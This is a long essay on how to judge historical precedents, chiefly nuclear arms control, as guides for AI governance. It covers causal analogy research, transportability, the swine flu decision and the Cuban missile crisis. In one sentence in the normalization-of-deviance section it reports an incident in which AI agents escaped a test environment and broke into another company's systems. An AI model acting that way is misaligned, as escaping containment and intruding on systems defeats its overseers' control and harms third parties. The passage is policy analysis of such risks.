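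Cold is a preventive cause here, meaning it makes the outcome less likely. If a measure succeeded in the precedent despite some obstacle, and the target lacks that obstacle, the difference strengthens the lesson. Suppose nuclear inspections worked even though governments could hide small plants underground. If large data centres turned out to be harder to hide, that would be a reason to expect more from inspections of AI.

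The psychologists Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak tested in 2008 whether people reason this way. *Analogical and Category-Based Inference* (Holyoak, Lee and Lu, 2010) describes the design. Participants learned about a source case with three causes, two that tended to produce an effect and one that tended to prevent it. The effect occurred in the source case, where all three causes were present. Participants then judged two new cases, one with all three causes and the other with only the two productive ones. They rated the second case as less similar to the source but thought the effect was more likely to occur in it.

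Their answer matches the usual mathematics for combining independent causes. Suppose that each of the two productive causes, acting alone, brings about the effect half the time, and that the preventive cause blocks it half the time. Without the preventive cause, the effect occurs with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75 per cent. With it, the probability is 37.5 per cent.

Colhoun and Gentner (2009) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. Lee and Holyoak had argued that existing theories of analogy could not explain it, because those theories tied the strength of an inference to the quality of the overall match. Colhoun and Gentner answered that people first use the analogy to carry over the causal relations, as structure-mapping theory describes, and then work out the effect by ordinary causal reasoning. On either account, the quality of the match between two cases is not enough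 alone to determine how likely the outcome is.

An obstacle that both cases share may still help an auditor identify the right precedent. Lee and Holyoak (2010), in *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference*, gave 45 students a description of an invented liver disease in rats. The disease had two types, and in both a hormone and an enzyme tended to cause it. In one type, the body responded to the enzyme by making an antibody that blocked the enzyme's effect. In the other, the antibody responded to the hormone and blocked that instead. The students then read reports on human patients and judged how likely each patient was to have each type.

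Some reports named the exact substances, which revealed the type, so the antibody should make the disease seem less likely. Other reports mentioned only "a hormone" and "an enzyme", so the students could not tell the types apart unless the report also identified what had triggered the antibody. Here the antibody should make the students more confident that the patient had the matching type, even though it works against the disease. Their judgements fitted both predictions closely.

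*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) claims that one difference between AI and earlier technologies strengthens a lesson from past disasters. Its central idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had noticed on earlier flights that hot gas was eroding the seals in the booster rockets, but each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation departs from its own safety standards without disaster and gradually comes to treat the departure as normal.

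Barkett and colleagues find similar drift before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms:

- Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success creates false assurance.
- Information about dangers fails to reach the people who make the decisions.
- Regulators lose their independence from the industry.

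They see all four in AI companies today, and conclude that a company could follow every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

Barkett and colleagues consider the objection that engineers can inspect a rocket seal and measure its erosion, whereas the failures of AI systems are more diffuse and harder to measure. They reply that this disanalogy, if anything, "heightens the concern", because people can't correct what they can't see.

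The reply is convincing for false assurance, because a company that can't see its near misses will count more of its releases as successes. It is less convincing for the drift itself. Challenger's engineers saw the damage and came to accept it, but people who never notice a warning sign can't get used to it, though they may still cause an accident in another way. The difference strengthens one step of the mechanism and may weaken another, and the historical cases don't show which effect is larger. Also, not all AI failures are hard to see. The paper cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

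The same difference weakens another lesson in the paper. Barkett and colleagues recommend investigating AI failures on the model of the US National Transportation Safety Board, because investigators of the earlier disasters could establish what had gone wrong and propose reforms. People would learn much less from an investigation if nobody could reconstruct how an AI system had failed. Barkett and colleagues accept that a sufficiently large AI failure may not be clear enough to learn from.

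Another difference, which could act as a preventive cause, is that AI developers discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and many employ large safety teams. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough while the organisational structures remain the same, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. They suggest testing it by tracking how companies revise their safety policies over time. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if deviance is becoming normal.

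### Correcting for a difference

Some differences leave a mechanism intact but change how often it works. Medical researchers face this problem when they want to apply a trial's results to people who are older or sicker than those in the trial. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) calls this the problem of transportability and separates the differences that researchers can adjust for from those that rule out any generalization.

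Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that the literature on generalization is mostly about "threats", meaning explanations of what could go wrong. Researchers rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying a result elsewhere, partly because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". By listing threats, a researcher can look prudent without inviting the criticism that a stated assumption would attract. A bare list of disanalogies has the same defect, because it leaves out what would have to be true for the lesson to hold.

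*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the simplest correction, for two populations that differ only in their mix of ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population. The left side is the probability of outcome y in that population if somebody carries out measure x. The letter z stands for a group, such as people of a certain age. The formula multiplies each group's probability of y under x in the original population by that group's share of the target population, then adds up the results.

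An invented example shows how this can affect a policy lesson. Suppose an inspection scheme works in 80 per cent of countries where the government cooperates and in 20 per cent of countries where it does not. In the precedent, 90 per cent of governments cooperated, but in the target only 30 per cent would.

| | Precedent | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with cooperation | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 |
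| Successes without cooperation | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 |
| Expected success | 74 per cent | 38 per cent |

The expected success rate falls by almost half, but the mechanism still works wherever governments cooperate, so an auditor would keep the lesson and amend it.

The correction assumes that the rates of 80 and 20 per cent also apply in the target, but they may not. If nobody knew how to tell a dangerous AI system from a harmless one, even a willing government could not show inspectors what they needed to see. Cooperation would then not help, and the scheme might work in only 20 per cent of countries, while the formula would still give 38 per cent. Changing the weights can't correct this error, because the disanalogy has removed a step from the mechanism.

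To decide whether a causal effect found in one population can be transferred to another, researchers draw a diagram of the causes at work and mark where the two populations might differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) proves that they can transfer the effect if and only if a certain pattern does not appear in the diagram. If it does appear, no combination of experiments in the first population and observations in the second will give the answer, so researchers would have to make further assumptions or experiment in the second population.

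One historical case cannot supply the rates the formula needs. The nuclear non-proliferation regime has existed only once, and its record is consistent both with a measure that would nearly always work and with one that would usually fail but happened to succeed. If governments cooperated, the record doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Treating each country as a separate case helps less than it might seem, because the countries dealt with the same inspectorate and reacted to one another.

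The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks scientists can sometimes reasonably generalize from one experiment if they have enough control over the materials and know the background conditions well, but nobody had that kind of control over the Cold War.

How people choose cases can make the problem worse. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They point out that the cases show how organisations drift, "not how often they end in failure". To estimate how often, they would also need data on organisations that drifted for years without an accident, which public inquiries don't cover.

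An auditor without numbers can still use the formula by asking whether a difference changes how often a condition is met or what happens when it is met. Having fewer cooperative governments would change how often the condition is met, and the auditor would usually have to amend the lesson. If cooperation no longer helped inspectors, the auditor would have to drop the lesson or find evidence for it in the target.

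### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule can decide which differences matter. Simple rules let through too many bad arguments, so philosophers add conditions, but the improved rules still have gaps. Even requiring a causal connection is not enough. Living under water is causally connected with having gills, but whales live under water and have no gills. Norton argues that people always have to fill some gap by intuition. Bartha's model also depends on judgements about causes and explanations, and a fully formal theory would need rules for those too.

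According to Norton, a good analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both cases. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit area, as happens when the rising sun strikes mountain peaks on Earth. He inferred that the moon had mountains. The inference worked because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in the same way in both places, regardless of how closely the moon resembled the Earth in other respects.

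Norton recommends improving an analogy by doing further research into the facts. Engineers do this with the Reynolds analogy, which compares the friction that slows a fluid in a pipe with the loss of heat through the pipe's walls. Friction is easier to measure, so they use it to estimate the heat loss. They have found by measurement, rather than by weighing up similarities and differences, that the analogy is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids.

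Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule and says the articulation model was never meant to be one. The model offers guidance, but its users still have to judge which factors are critical. His main criticism is that Norton's account fits only some good analogies. It fits Galileo's, because he already understood how light and shadow work. But a mathematician can find the conjecture about boxes plausible before knowing of any theorem that covers both rectangles and boxes. Such a theorem usually comes later, and once somebody has proved it, the analogy is no longer necessary.

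Policy arguments from precedent are usually closer to the boxes example than to the moon example, because people cite a precedent when the general claim is still in doubt. Bartha's model therefore suits the early stage of such an argument, when the question is whether an idea deserves study, and Norton's advice becomes more important later. Two auditors who use the same model may still disagree about whether a factor is critical, and they can settle that only by learning more about enrichment plants and chip factories.

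Bartha suggests that both sides could accept guidelines written for a single field. Archaeologists already work this way when they use the customs of living people to interpret ancient rock art. Among other things, they ask how stable such customs tend to be and how much they depend on the environment.

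## Why a precedent can stay useful despite real differences

Testing a precedent one lesson at a time is slow, and some critics would rather set the whole nuclear precedent aside because they consider AI too different. Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Michael Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, made one of the clearest cases for this in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025). They describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel whose members sell nuclear materials to countries that want energy and refuse countries that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.

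Kahn and Horowitz argue from three premises:

- **AI is general-purpose.** The most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses throughout the economy, and most of them have nothing to do with weapons.
- **AI has no input that a few countries can keep from everyone else.** Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, but people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely. Chips come closest to uranium, but smugglers already move them, and the few companies that lead in making them may not lead for long.
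- **The strategic value of AI is continuous.** A country either has the bomb or doesn't, and even a crude one transforms its position. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, like that of engines or aircraft carriers.

All three are largely true today, and together they make a strong case against any plan to completely stop AI from spreading. Whether they also rule out the other lessons people draw from nuclear history depends on the lesson.

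### What each premise defeats

AI's generality weakens lessons that assume most countries can do without the technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states gave up nuclear weapons and kept access to peaceful nuclear technology. A state that gave up advanced AI would also lose many of its peaceful uses, so it would want far more in return.

Some other lessons apply to AI despite its generality. For example, the United States vets the people who work with its nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that armed forces should take similar care over the people who run powerful AI systems. Vetting is needed because people in sensitive jobs are sometimes unreliable, and this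 remains true however many other uses the technology has.

When discussing copying, Kahn and Horowitz contrast AI knowledge with nuclear materials, but nuclear knowledge spreads too. Panda points out that Manhattan Project scientists knew, even before the first test, that the bomb had no essential secret that could stop others from building one. Governments therefore concentrated on the material. The more relevant difference is what a copy is worth, since a state with a copied bomb design still has no bomb, while somebody with a copied model has the finished product. This undermines the lesson that controlling an input can shut others out permanently. The precedent can still teach that such control delays them, which Kahn and Horowitz accept. They say that export controls buy a country "a window of time" before its competitors catch up, and that the real question is what to do with it.

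AI's continuous value matters for lessons that depend on a threshold. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had set off a nuclear explosion before 1 January 1967. IAEA inspectors look for missing "significant quantities" of uranium or plutonium, and physics largely determines how much is significant. Panda thinks a comparable figure for computing power would be much harder to set, because data, training methods and system design also matter. But treaties between states that already have the bomb often don't need such a threshold, because they limit how many weapons each side may keep, which is a matter of degree.

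Kahn and Horowitz also concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make the value of AI more like that of the bomb, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Iskander Rehman weighs the same possibility in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. A superintelligent system might disable an enemy's defences and command systems all at once, or it might take decades to change the balance of power, as electricity did, because countries would first have to learn to use it.

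If the lasting advantage did appear, AI would resemble nuclear weapons more closely, but at least one lesson from nuclear history would apply less well. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest training runs to each other so that neither is taken by surprise. Both have a reason to sign if neither expects a small lead to last, but a country that expected a permanent monopoly would have little reason to declare its training runs to its rival.

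Kahn and Horowitz would prefer to model AI governance on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, or on the law of the sea. These precedents need the same scrutiny as the nuclear one. For example, a drug's formula stays the same after approval, whereas a company can keep changing an AI model after release. Someone would have to check whether that difference matters to the lesson about drug approval.

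### Three uses that need less similarity

Hatz argues that critics of the nuclear precedent overlook much of what people use it for. Hatz reviewed 43 works, found by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and then following up their references. Each work focused on AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that called for existing treaties to cover particular uses of AI.

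These rules favour writers who found the precedent useful, because an essay arguing that nuclear history offers no lessons could easily fail one of them. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the precedent, but it can't show how often they were right to use it.

The borrowing looks different in each of Hatz's four problem areas:

| Problem area | An example from the review |
|---|---|
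| Early development of a transformative technology | Ord studies how Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the Manhattan Project |
| International security | Stafford and colleagues model a race to build AI as a mixture of an arms race and a race for a patent |
| International institutions and agreements | Baker asks whether methods for verifying arms control could work on chips |
| Domestic safety regulation | Wasil and colleagues adapt the nuclear rule that operators must show their risks are below a set level |

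Across these areas, Hatz identifies three uses of the precedent that need much less similarity than copying a policy would. It supplies concepts for analysing AI, widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, and provides warnings about what fails.

Nuclear strategists spent decades developing ideas about deterrence and stability, and Rehman thinks no other body of strategic thought is as rich. One of these ideas is mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of rivals sabotaging its AI infrastructure would deter any power from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence. Comparing the two concepts helps to pinpoint what is new. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas sabotage would have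 to come before the rival finished its system.

People can borrow a concept in this way without claiming that the two cases will turn out alike. But anyone who predicts that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace is drawing a lesson, and has to explain how the threat would work. For one thing, governments would have to know how close their rivals were to superintelligence. In 1949, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute article, anything similar is unlikely to reveal the first superintelligence.

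A precedent needs the least similarity to AI when it is used only to widen the range of options people consider. In the 1940s, officials and scientists seriously proposed that nations hand over dangerous nuclear work to an international body. According to Hatz, this history makes it more respectable to discuss equally bold plans for AI, such as an international monopoly over computing resources. The argument requires only that serious people once considered a plan this bold. But it achieves very little, because a plan can deserve discussion without being likely to work, and the nuclear proposals failed.

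### Whether a warning needs a shared mechanism

Hatz writes that when people use the precedent as a warning, "the differences are precisely what generate insight", but this is true only of some warnings.

Ord's study draws a warning from the Manhattan Project, which failed to keep its ideas from the Soviet Union despite extraordinary security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system, in the hope that secrecy will give them enough time. Like a recommendation, this warning would lose its support if the wartime leaks had causes that AI companies don't share.

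The many critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that methods designed for tangible materials will struggle with software that changes quickly. This warning doesn't require a shared mechanism, because it depends on AI lacking something that the nuclear mechanism used. However, critics need evidence about AI itself to show that inspections of AI would fail.

Warnings transfer more easily than recommendations. If a policy needs five steps to succeed, recommending it based on nuclear history requires finding a counterpart for all five, while warning against it requires only one obstacle that blocked it before and still exists. In nuclear history, that obstacle was often political, and governments can distrust each other as much over software as over warheads. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, call the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "troubled" but keep its lessons about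 verification. They say that limited technology held verification back to some extent but that politics was the main obstacle, and they expect the same for AI.

Daley's article gives an example of a well-stated warning. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could help settle the question, but they could also spy. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

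Following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Daley identifies the mechanism as a conflict between assurance and secrecy, in which the access that reassures one side also exposes the other side's secrets. People checking a data centre's records might likewise learn how a company trains its models. Daley adds that the warning is useful only if both governments already want some restraint.

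Because the mechanism is explicit, an auditor can look for a difference that breaks it. One such difference could be a chip that uses cryptography to confirm how much computing somebody did without revealing what it was for. If such chips worked well enough, checking would no longer expose secrets, and the warning would be much weaker. Daley doubts the chips would remove the problem. Limiting what inspectors see leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more access.

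Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises the nuclear analogy but keeps its warning about concentrating power in one person. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons argues that the heads of leading AI companies also make individual decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons recognises that the harm from AI would come differently, through people misusing a released model, and quotes the view that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to a public release. This difference does not affect the warning, which depends on nobody being able to stop one person's mistake. The warning would fail if boards or regulators turned out to have the power to overrule company heads on these decisions.

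### Differences that policy created

Nuclear governance created some of the differences that critics cite. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) write that "hard lines" separate peaceful from military uses of nuclear technology, but not of AI. The same AI system that helps chemists find a medicine could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Their evidence for the nuclear line is American arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

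This example fits Röhrlich's view that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. The countries stay on the peaceful side partly because they agreed to. A country with its own enrichment plant could use it to make reactor fuel and then keep enriching to make bomb material. Röhrlich adds that governments adopted the rules they were willing to accept, although more foolproof ones were available.

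The small number of nuclear-armed states is also partly a result of policy. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a document in which Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. He thought many others could follow, as the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. The United States and the Soviet Union then cooperated to limit the spread, and their talks led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Those four countries never built a bomb, though some of them might have decided against one even without the treaty. But someone comparing technologies in the early 1960s would probably have described nuclear weapons much as critics now describe AI, as getting cheaper and soon to be everywhere. According to Röhrlich, several of the people who shaped the early nuclear order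 thought they could not stop the spread.

An auditor should ask what caused a difference between the precedent and AI. If the difference exists because governments acted on the earlier technology, it is a poor objection to a proposal that they do the same for AI. For example, the lack of international AI inspectors is not an argument against appointing some.

This reply has limits, because governments did not create the physics. Panda notes that only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for the core of a bomb. Negotiators could argue about how much of them a country could be allowed to have, and inspectors could measure it. If nobody finds an equally good quantity to measure in AI, governments may be willing to draw a line but not know where to draw it.

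### Structural and contingent consequences

Qadri and colleagues offer a more systematic way to separate what a technology makes unavoidable from what people choose. Anyone who compares two technologies has to specify three things:

- **The site** is the human activity that the technology affects. At the site of news, the telegraph shortened the time between an event and its report. At the site of commodity trading, it helped to create modern financial speculation.
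- **The governing logic** is the principle by which the technology organises that activity.
- **The technical mechanism** is the machinery that puts the principle into practice. This is narrower than the mechanism of a precedent, which also includes what people and governments did.

Structural consequences follow from a technology's mechanism, while contingent consequences depend on choices that are still open. The end of scribes' copying errors was a structural consequence of the printing press, because the press could produce thousands of identical copies. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also required translations into everyday languages and princes who protected the reformers.

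Qadri and colleagues apply the framework to the search for information. They compare the library index with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots:

| | Library index | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Finding information | Finding information | Finding information |
| Governing logic | Point to a source | Point to a source | Infer a probable answer |
| Technical mechanism | Entries with page or shelf numbers | Software that ranks web pages | Prediction of the next fragment of text |
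| What the user gets | Directions to a source | Directions to a source | A finished answer |

The index and the search engine have different mechanisms but the same logic, so a lesson about how readers trace a claim to its origin can often apply to both. That lesson does not carry over to the language model, because training blends patterns from an enormous number of texts and the model's answer no longer has a single author or address. A sentence from a scientific journal and one from an online forum can come out in identical prose. Qadri and colleagues call this loss of provenance structural, because the model cannot produce its answers any other way.

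One objection is that many chatbots now look up documents and cite them. Qadri and colleagues reply that users still mainly read the model's rewritten version of what it finds, so the loss becomes partial instead of total. This reply is only partly convincing, because if designers can reduce the loss by adding a search step, how much of it users experience depends on design. Qadri and colleagues also suggest systems that only query and summarise fixed, traceable databases. Whether the loss counts as structural seems to depend on whether "the technology" means the language model alone or the whole product built around it.

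They acknowledge that the line is open to dispute and give an example. Nobody can trace a model's claim to an editor the way a reader can trace a signed encyclopedia article. This opacity might be an unavoidable result of training on so much text, or it might result from decisions not to publish the training data or not to invest in research on how models work inside. They see making such disagreements possible as part of the framework's purpose.

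Distinguishing structural from contingent differences is useful for the nuclear comparison, even if the line between them is unclear. People can copy a trained model because it is software, which is a structural difference, but whether a company publishes the model is contingent. Kahn and Horowitz observe that companies want to make their models widely available to profit from them, but a company can sell access over the internet and keep the model on its own computers. A lesson that depends on nobody being able to copy the technology is therefore much less likely to apply to AI than one that depends on companies keeping their best models private.

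### Why a verdict needs a date

Contingent differences can become harder to change over time. Qadri and colleagues note that large technical systems start out flexible and gradually turn into infrastructure that everyone takes for granted. A design choice that a regulator could easily reverse today may be practically fixed in ten years.

Klyman and Piliero's article shows how quickly a list of differences can become outdated. In September 2024 they listed ten features that they thought AI had and nuclear weapons lacked. One was that AI "isn't highly regulated", though the European Union's AI Act had entered into force the month before. A Hoover Institution paper reports that laws in California and New York also took effect in 2026, imposing transparency and safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. Whether or not this amounts to heavy regulation, the entry now needs a qualification.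 Another listed difference was that AI is becoming much cheaper. McNamara expected nuclear weapons to become much cheaper too, so whether this is a difference depends on which year of nuclear history is used as the precedent.

The precedent can change as well. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. These events don't change how the superpowers reached agreement in the 1960s, so a lesson about starting negotiations can still hold, but anyone drawing a lesson about how long such agreements last has to account for them.

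Researchers have changed which part of nuclear history they compare with AI. Hatz found that early studies often looked at the discovery of fission and the first attempts at control in the 1940s, while more recent ones look at later treaties and inspections. Hatz suspects the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

An auditor should therefore date each verdict and name the facts that would overturn it. A superintelligent system that gave its creator a lasting lead would overturn Kahn and Horowitz's verdict of June 2025, because the value of AI would then no longer be continuous. The verdict could also be overturned if freely available models fell too far behind the leaders to serve most business, criminal and military purposes. Kahn and Horowitz argue that controlling the few leading companies will achieve little if freely available models are good enough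 for those purposes, so such a gap would strengthen the case for controlling the leaders' chips.

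## Procedures for listing and judging differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard professors who taught government officials how to use history, published the best-known routine for judging a precedent in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. They had noticed that people facing a new problem tend to ask at once what to do, and that the only history they discuss is often an analogy from somebody's memory. To correct this, they proposed a set of short written exercises.

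### Neustadt and May's worksheets

In the first exercise, officials sort their beliefs about the situation into three lists, headed known, unclear and presumed. A presumption is something people take for granted without checking. The New York Review of Books' review of the book describes a fiasco that this list might have prevented. In July 1979 a senator told President Carter about rumours of Soviet combat troops in Cuba. Officials presumed that the troops had just arrived, in breach of agreements made after the missile crisis of 1962. In fact they had almost certainly been there since 1962, and no agreement excluded them. By the time the administration found this out, the row had delayed an arms treaty by months and lost it many supporters in the Senate. Listing the troops' arrival date as unclear would have given officials a reason to check the files.

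The second exercise deals with analogies. The political scientist Graham Allison describes May's classroom version in a 2014 essay, which Quartz republished as *Could World War III be coming?*. Students wrote the analogy at the top of a sheet, drew a line down the middle, and listed at least three similarities on one side and three differences on the other. According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), May thought that anyone who could not find three of each needed to discuss the analogy further. The test therefore catches people who have hardly thought about a comparison, but a bad analogy can still pass it.

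A long list of differences can also mislead. In 1965, while President Johnson was deciding whether to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote him a nine-page memo comparing the American position with that of France in 1954. Bundy found almost no likenesses and many differences. For example, France had half a million troops in a major war that was unpopular at home, while the United States had made only a small commitment and had just re-elected its government by a large margin. These differences would have passed May's test. But France was close to defeat by 1954, and a fairer comparison would have been with France in 1950 or 1951, before its losses mounted. Bundy could also have asked whether America in 1968 might look like France in 1954. As The New York Review of Books points out, Bundy wrote the memo as advocacy and picked the year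 that made the cases look least alike.

Allison's own essay compares US-China relations in 2014 with relations between the European powers in 1914, and lists seven similarities and seven differences. Some of the differences make war more likely now. For example, the royal families of 1914 were related and their countries shared much of their culture, whereas the United States and China disagree about basic political values. Allison concluded that war was still unlikely, but more likely than he had thought before doing the exercise. The worksheet gives no method for getting from the fourteen entries to that conclusion, so another reader could accept all of them and become less worried.

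*Reasoning from History*, a syllabus by May, Neustadt and Zelikow (1996), recommends tracing the particular issue back to its beginning. It calls this a better use of history than analogy because the approach depends less on what the public already believes about the past. For AI, that would mean that before comparing AI to uranium, an analyst would study what earlier chip controls or safety promises achieved.

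### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with influenza. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The following month, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu. This alarmed experts, who believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide and half a million in the United States.

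Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the government's response from documents and interviews. The facts they report can fill both worksheets, although the choice of entries here is not Neustadt and May's own. The first describes the position on 10 March, when the CDC's advisory committee met to decide on a vaccine:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen recruits had been ill and one had died | Whether the virus would spread | A pandemic follows any major change in the virus's surface proteins |
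| Nobody had found the virus passing between people anywhere else | How severe the disease would be | One dose per person would be enough |
| People under 50 had no antibodies from earlier infection | Whether the virus was still circulating without symptoms | Officials could vaccinate 213 million people in three months |

The number of people infected belongs somewhere between the first two columns. Neustadt and Fineberg report that blood samples suggested as many as 500 recruits had been infected, while *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the figure at more than 200. Either number meant that the virus could pass between people.

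The second worksheet compares 1976 with 1918:

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Experts believed that both viruses were of the swine type | The 1918 virus spread around the world, and the 1976 virus had appeared in one camp |
| Both passed from person to person | Doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many victims in 1918 |
| Both threatened young adults | Manufacturers in 1976 could make a vaccine |

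The analogy passes May's test, with three entries on each side. What the differences imply depends on the lesson. If the lesson is that the government should order a vaccine, the lack of spread beyond Fort Dix is a weak objection, because manufacturers grow vaccine in eggs and needed to order them within about two weeks. The existence of a vaccine strengthens that lesson, since officials in 1918 had nothing comparable to order. But if the lesson is that the government should inject everybody before the next flu season, the lack of spread is a serious objection, because injecting a healthy population carries its own risks and officials didn't have to decide on it in March to secure the eggs.

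The committee never separated the two decisions. In their chapter *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg report that most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody argued for a number at the meeting. On those estimates, there was an 80 to 98 per cent chance that no pandemic would come, yet the plan barely addressed that outcome.

One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence about the disease would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. Alexander, a quiet man, did not press the point, and the meeting ended without an answer. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo in which he called the situation "go or no go". He offered four options, three apparently included to be rejected, and recommended vaccinating the whole population at a cost of $134 million. He cited the deaths of 1918 among the memo's opening facts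 and referred to a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. President Ford adopted the plan.

The pandemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder.

Neustadt and May later turned the unanswered question into a general exercise called "Alexander's question". In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg phrase it as "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" For swine flu, officials could have made the vaccine at once and agreed to start injecting it only after a second outbreak of a given size. The chapter also recommends that officials write down every assumption behind a decision, with odds where they are willing to give them, so that people can check the assumptions later.

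Sencer's staff rejected the stockpile because a vaccine takes about two weeks to work, flu makes people ill within days, and air travellers could carry it across the country before the clinics were ready. Sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak, which suggests that waiting could have led to deaths if the virus had returned. That risk is easier to overlook now that we know no pandemic came. But the committee could have weighed it only by discussing Alexander's question, and its failure to do so would have been a mistake even if the pandemic had come.

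### Pearl Harbor in the Cuban missile crisis

Neustadt and May's main example of officials using an analogy well comes from October 1962, when American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing the sites without warning. Several then objected that this would resemble Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

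*Pearl Harbor in Reverse* (Tierney 2007) uses Kennedy's secret recordings of meetings during the Cuban missile crisis to study the Pearl Harbor analogy. The analogy came up about a dozen times in a week, and participants drew different lessons from it. Marshall Carter, the deputy head of the CIA, used it to warn that a surprise attack could start a long war, as it had in 1941. George Ball, a senior diplomat, used it to argue that a surprise attack would be wrong and would appall allies. Kennedy had been doubtful about giving a warning before an attack, but favoured one after Ball spoke.

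Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison was silly and listed the differences. Japan had attacked without provocation, thousands of miles from its own shores. The Soviet Union was installing missiles ninety miles from Florida while denying it, and the United States had warned foreign powers for about 140 years to stay out of the Western Hemisphere.

These differences matter for deciding who was to blame for the crisis, but much less for Carter's lesson about escalation, because a country that loses people in a sudden raid may retaliate whoever provoked it. For Ball's lesson, the important likeness was the lack of warning, and Kennedy saw that he could remove it. If he announced the discovery of the missiles on a Friday and bombed them on the Saturday, he said, "It isn't Pearl Harbor in that sense. We've told everybody." Policymakers can therefore change a likeness,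 so an audit should record which entries are open to change.

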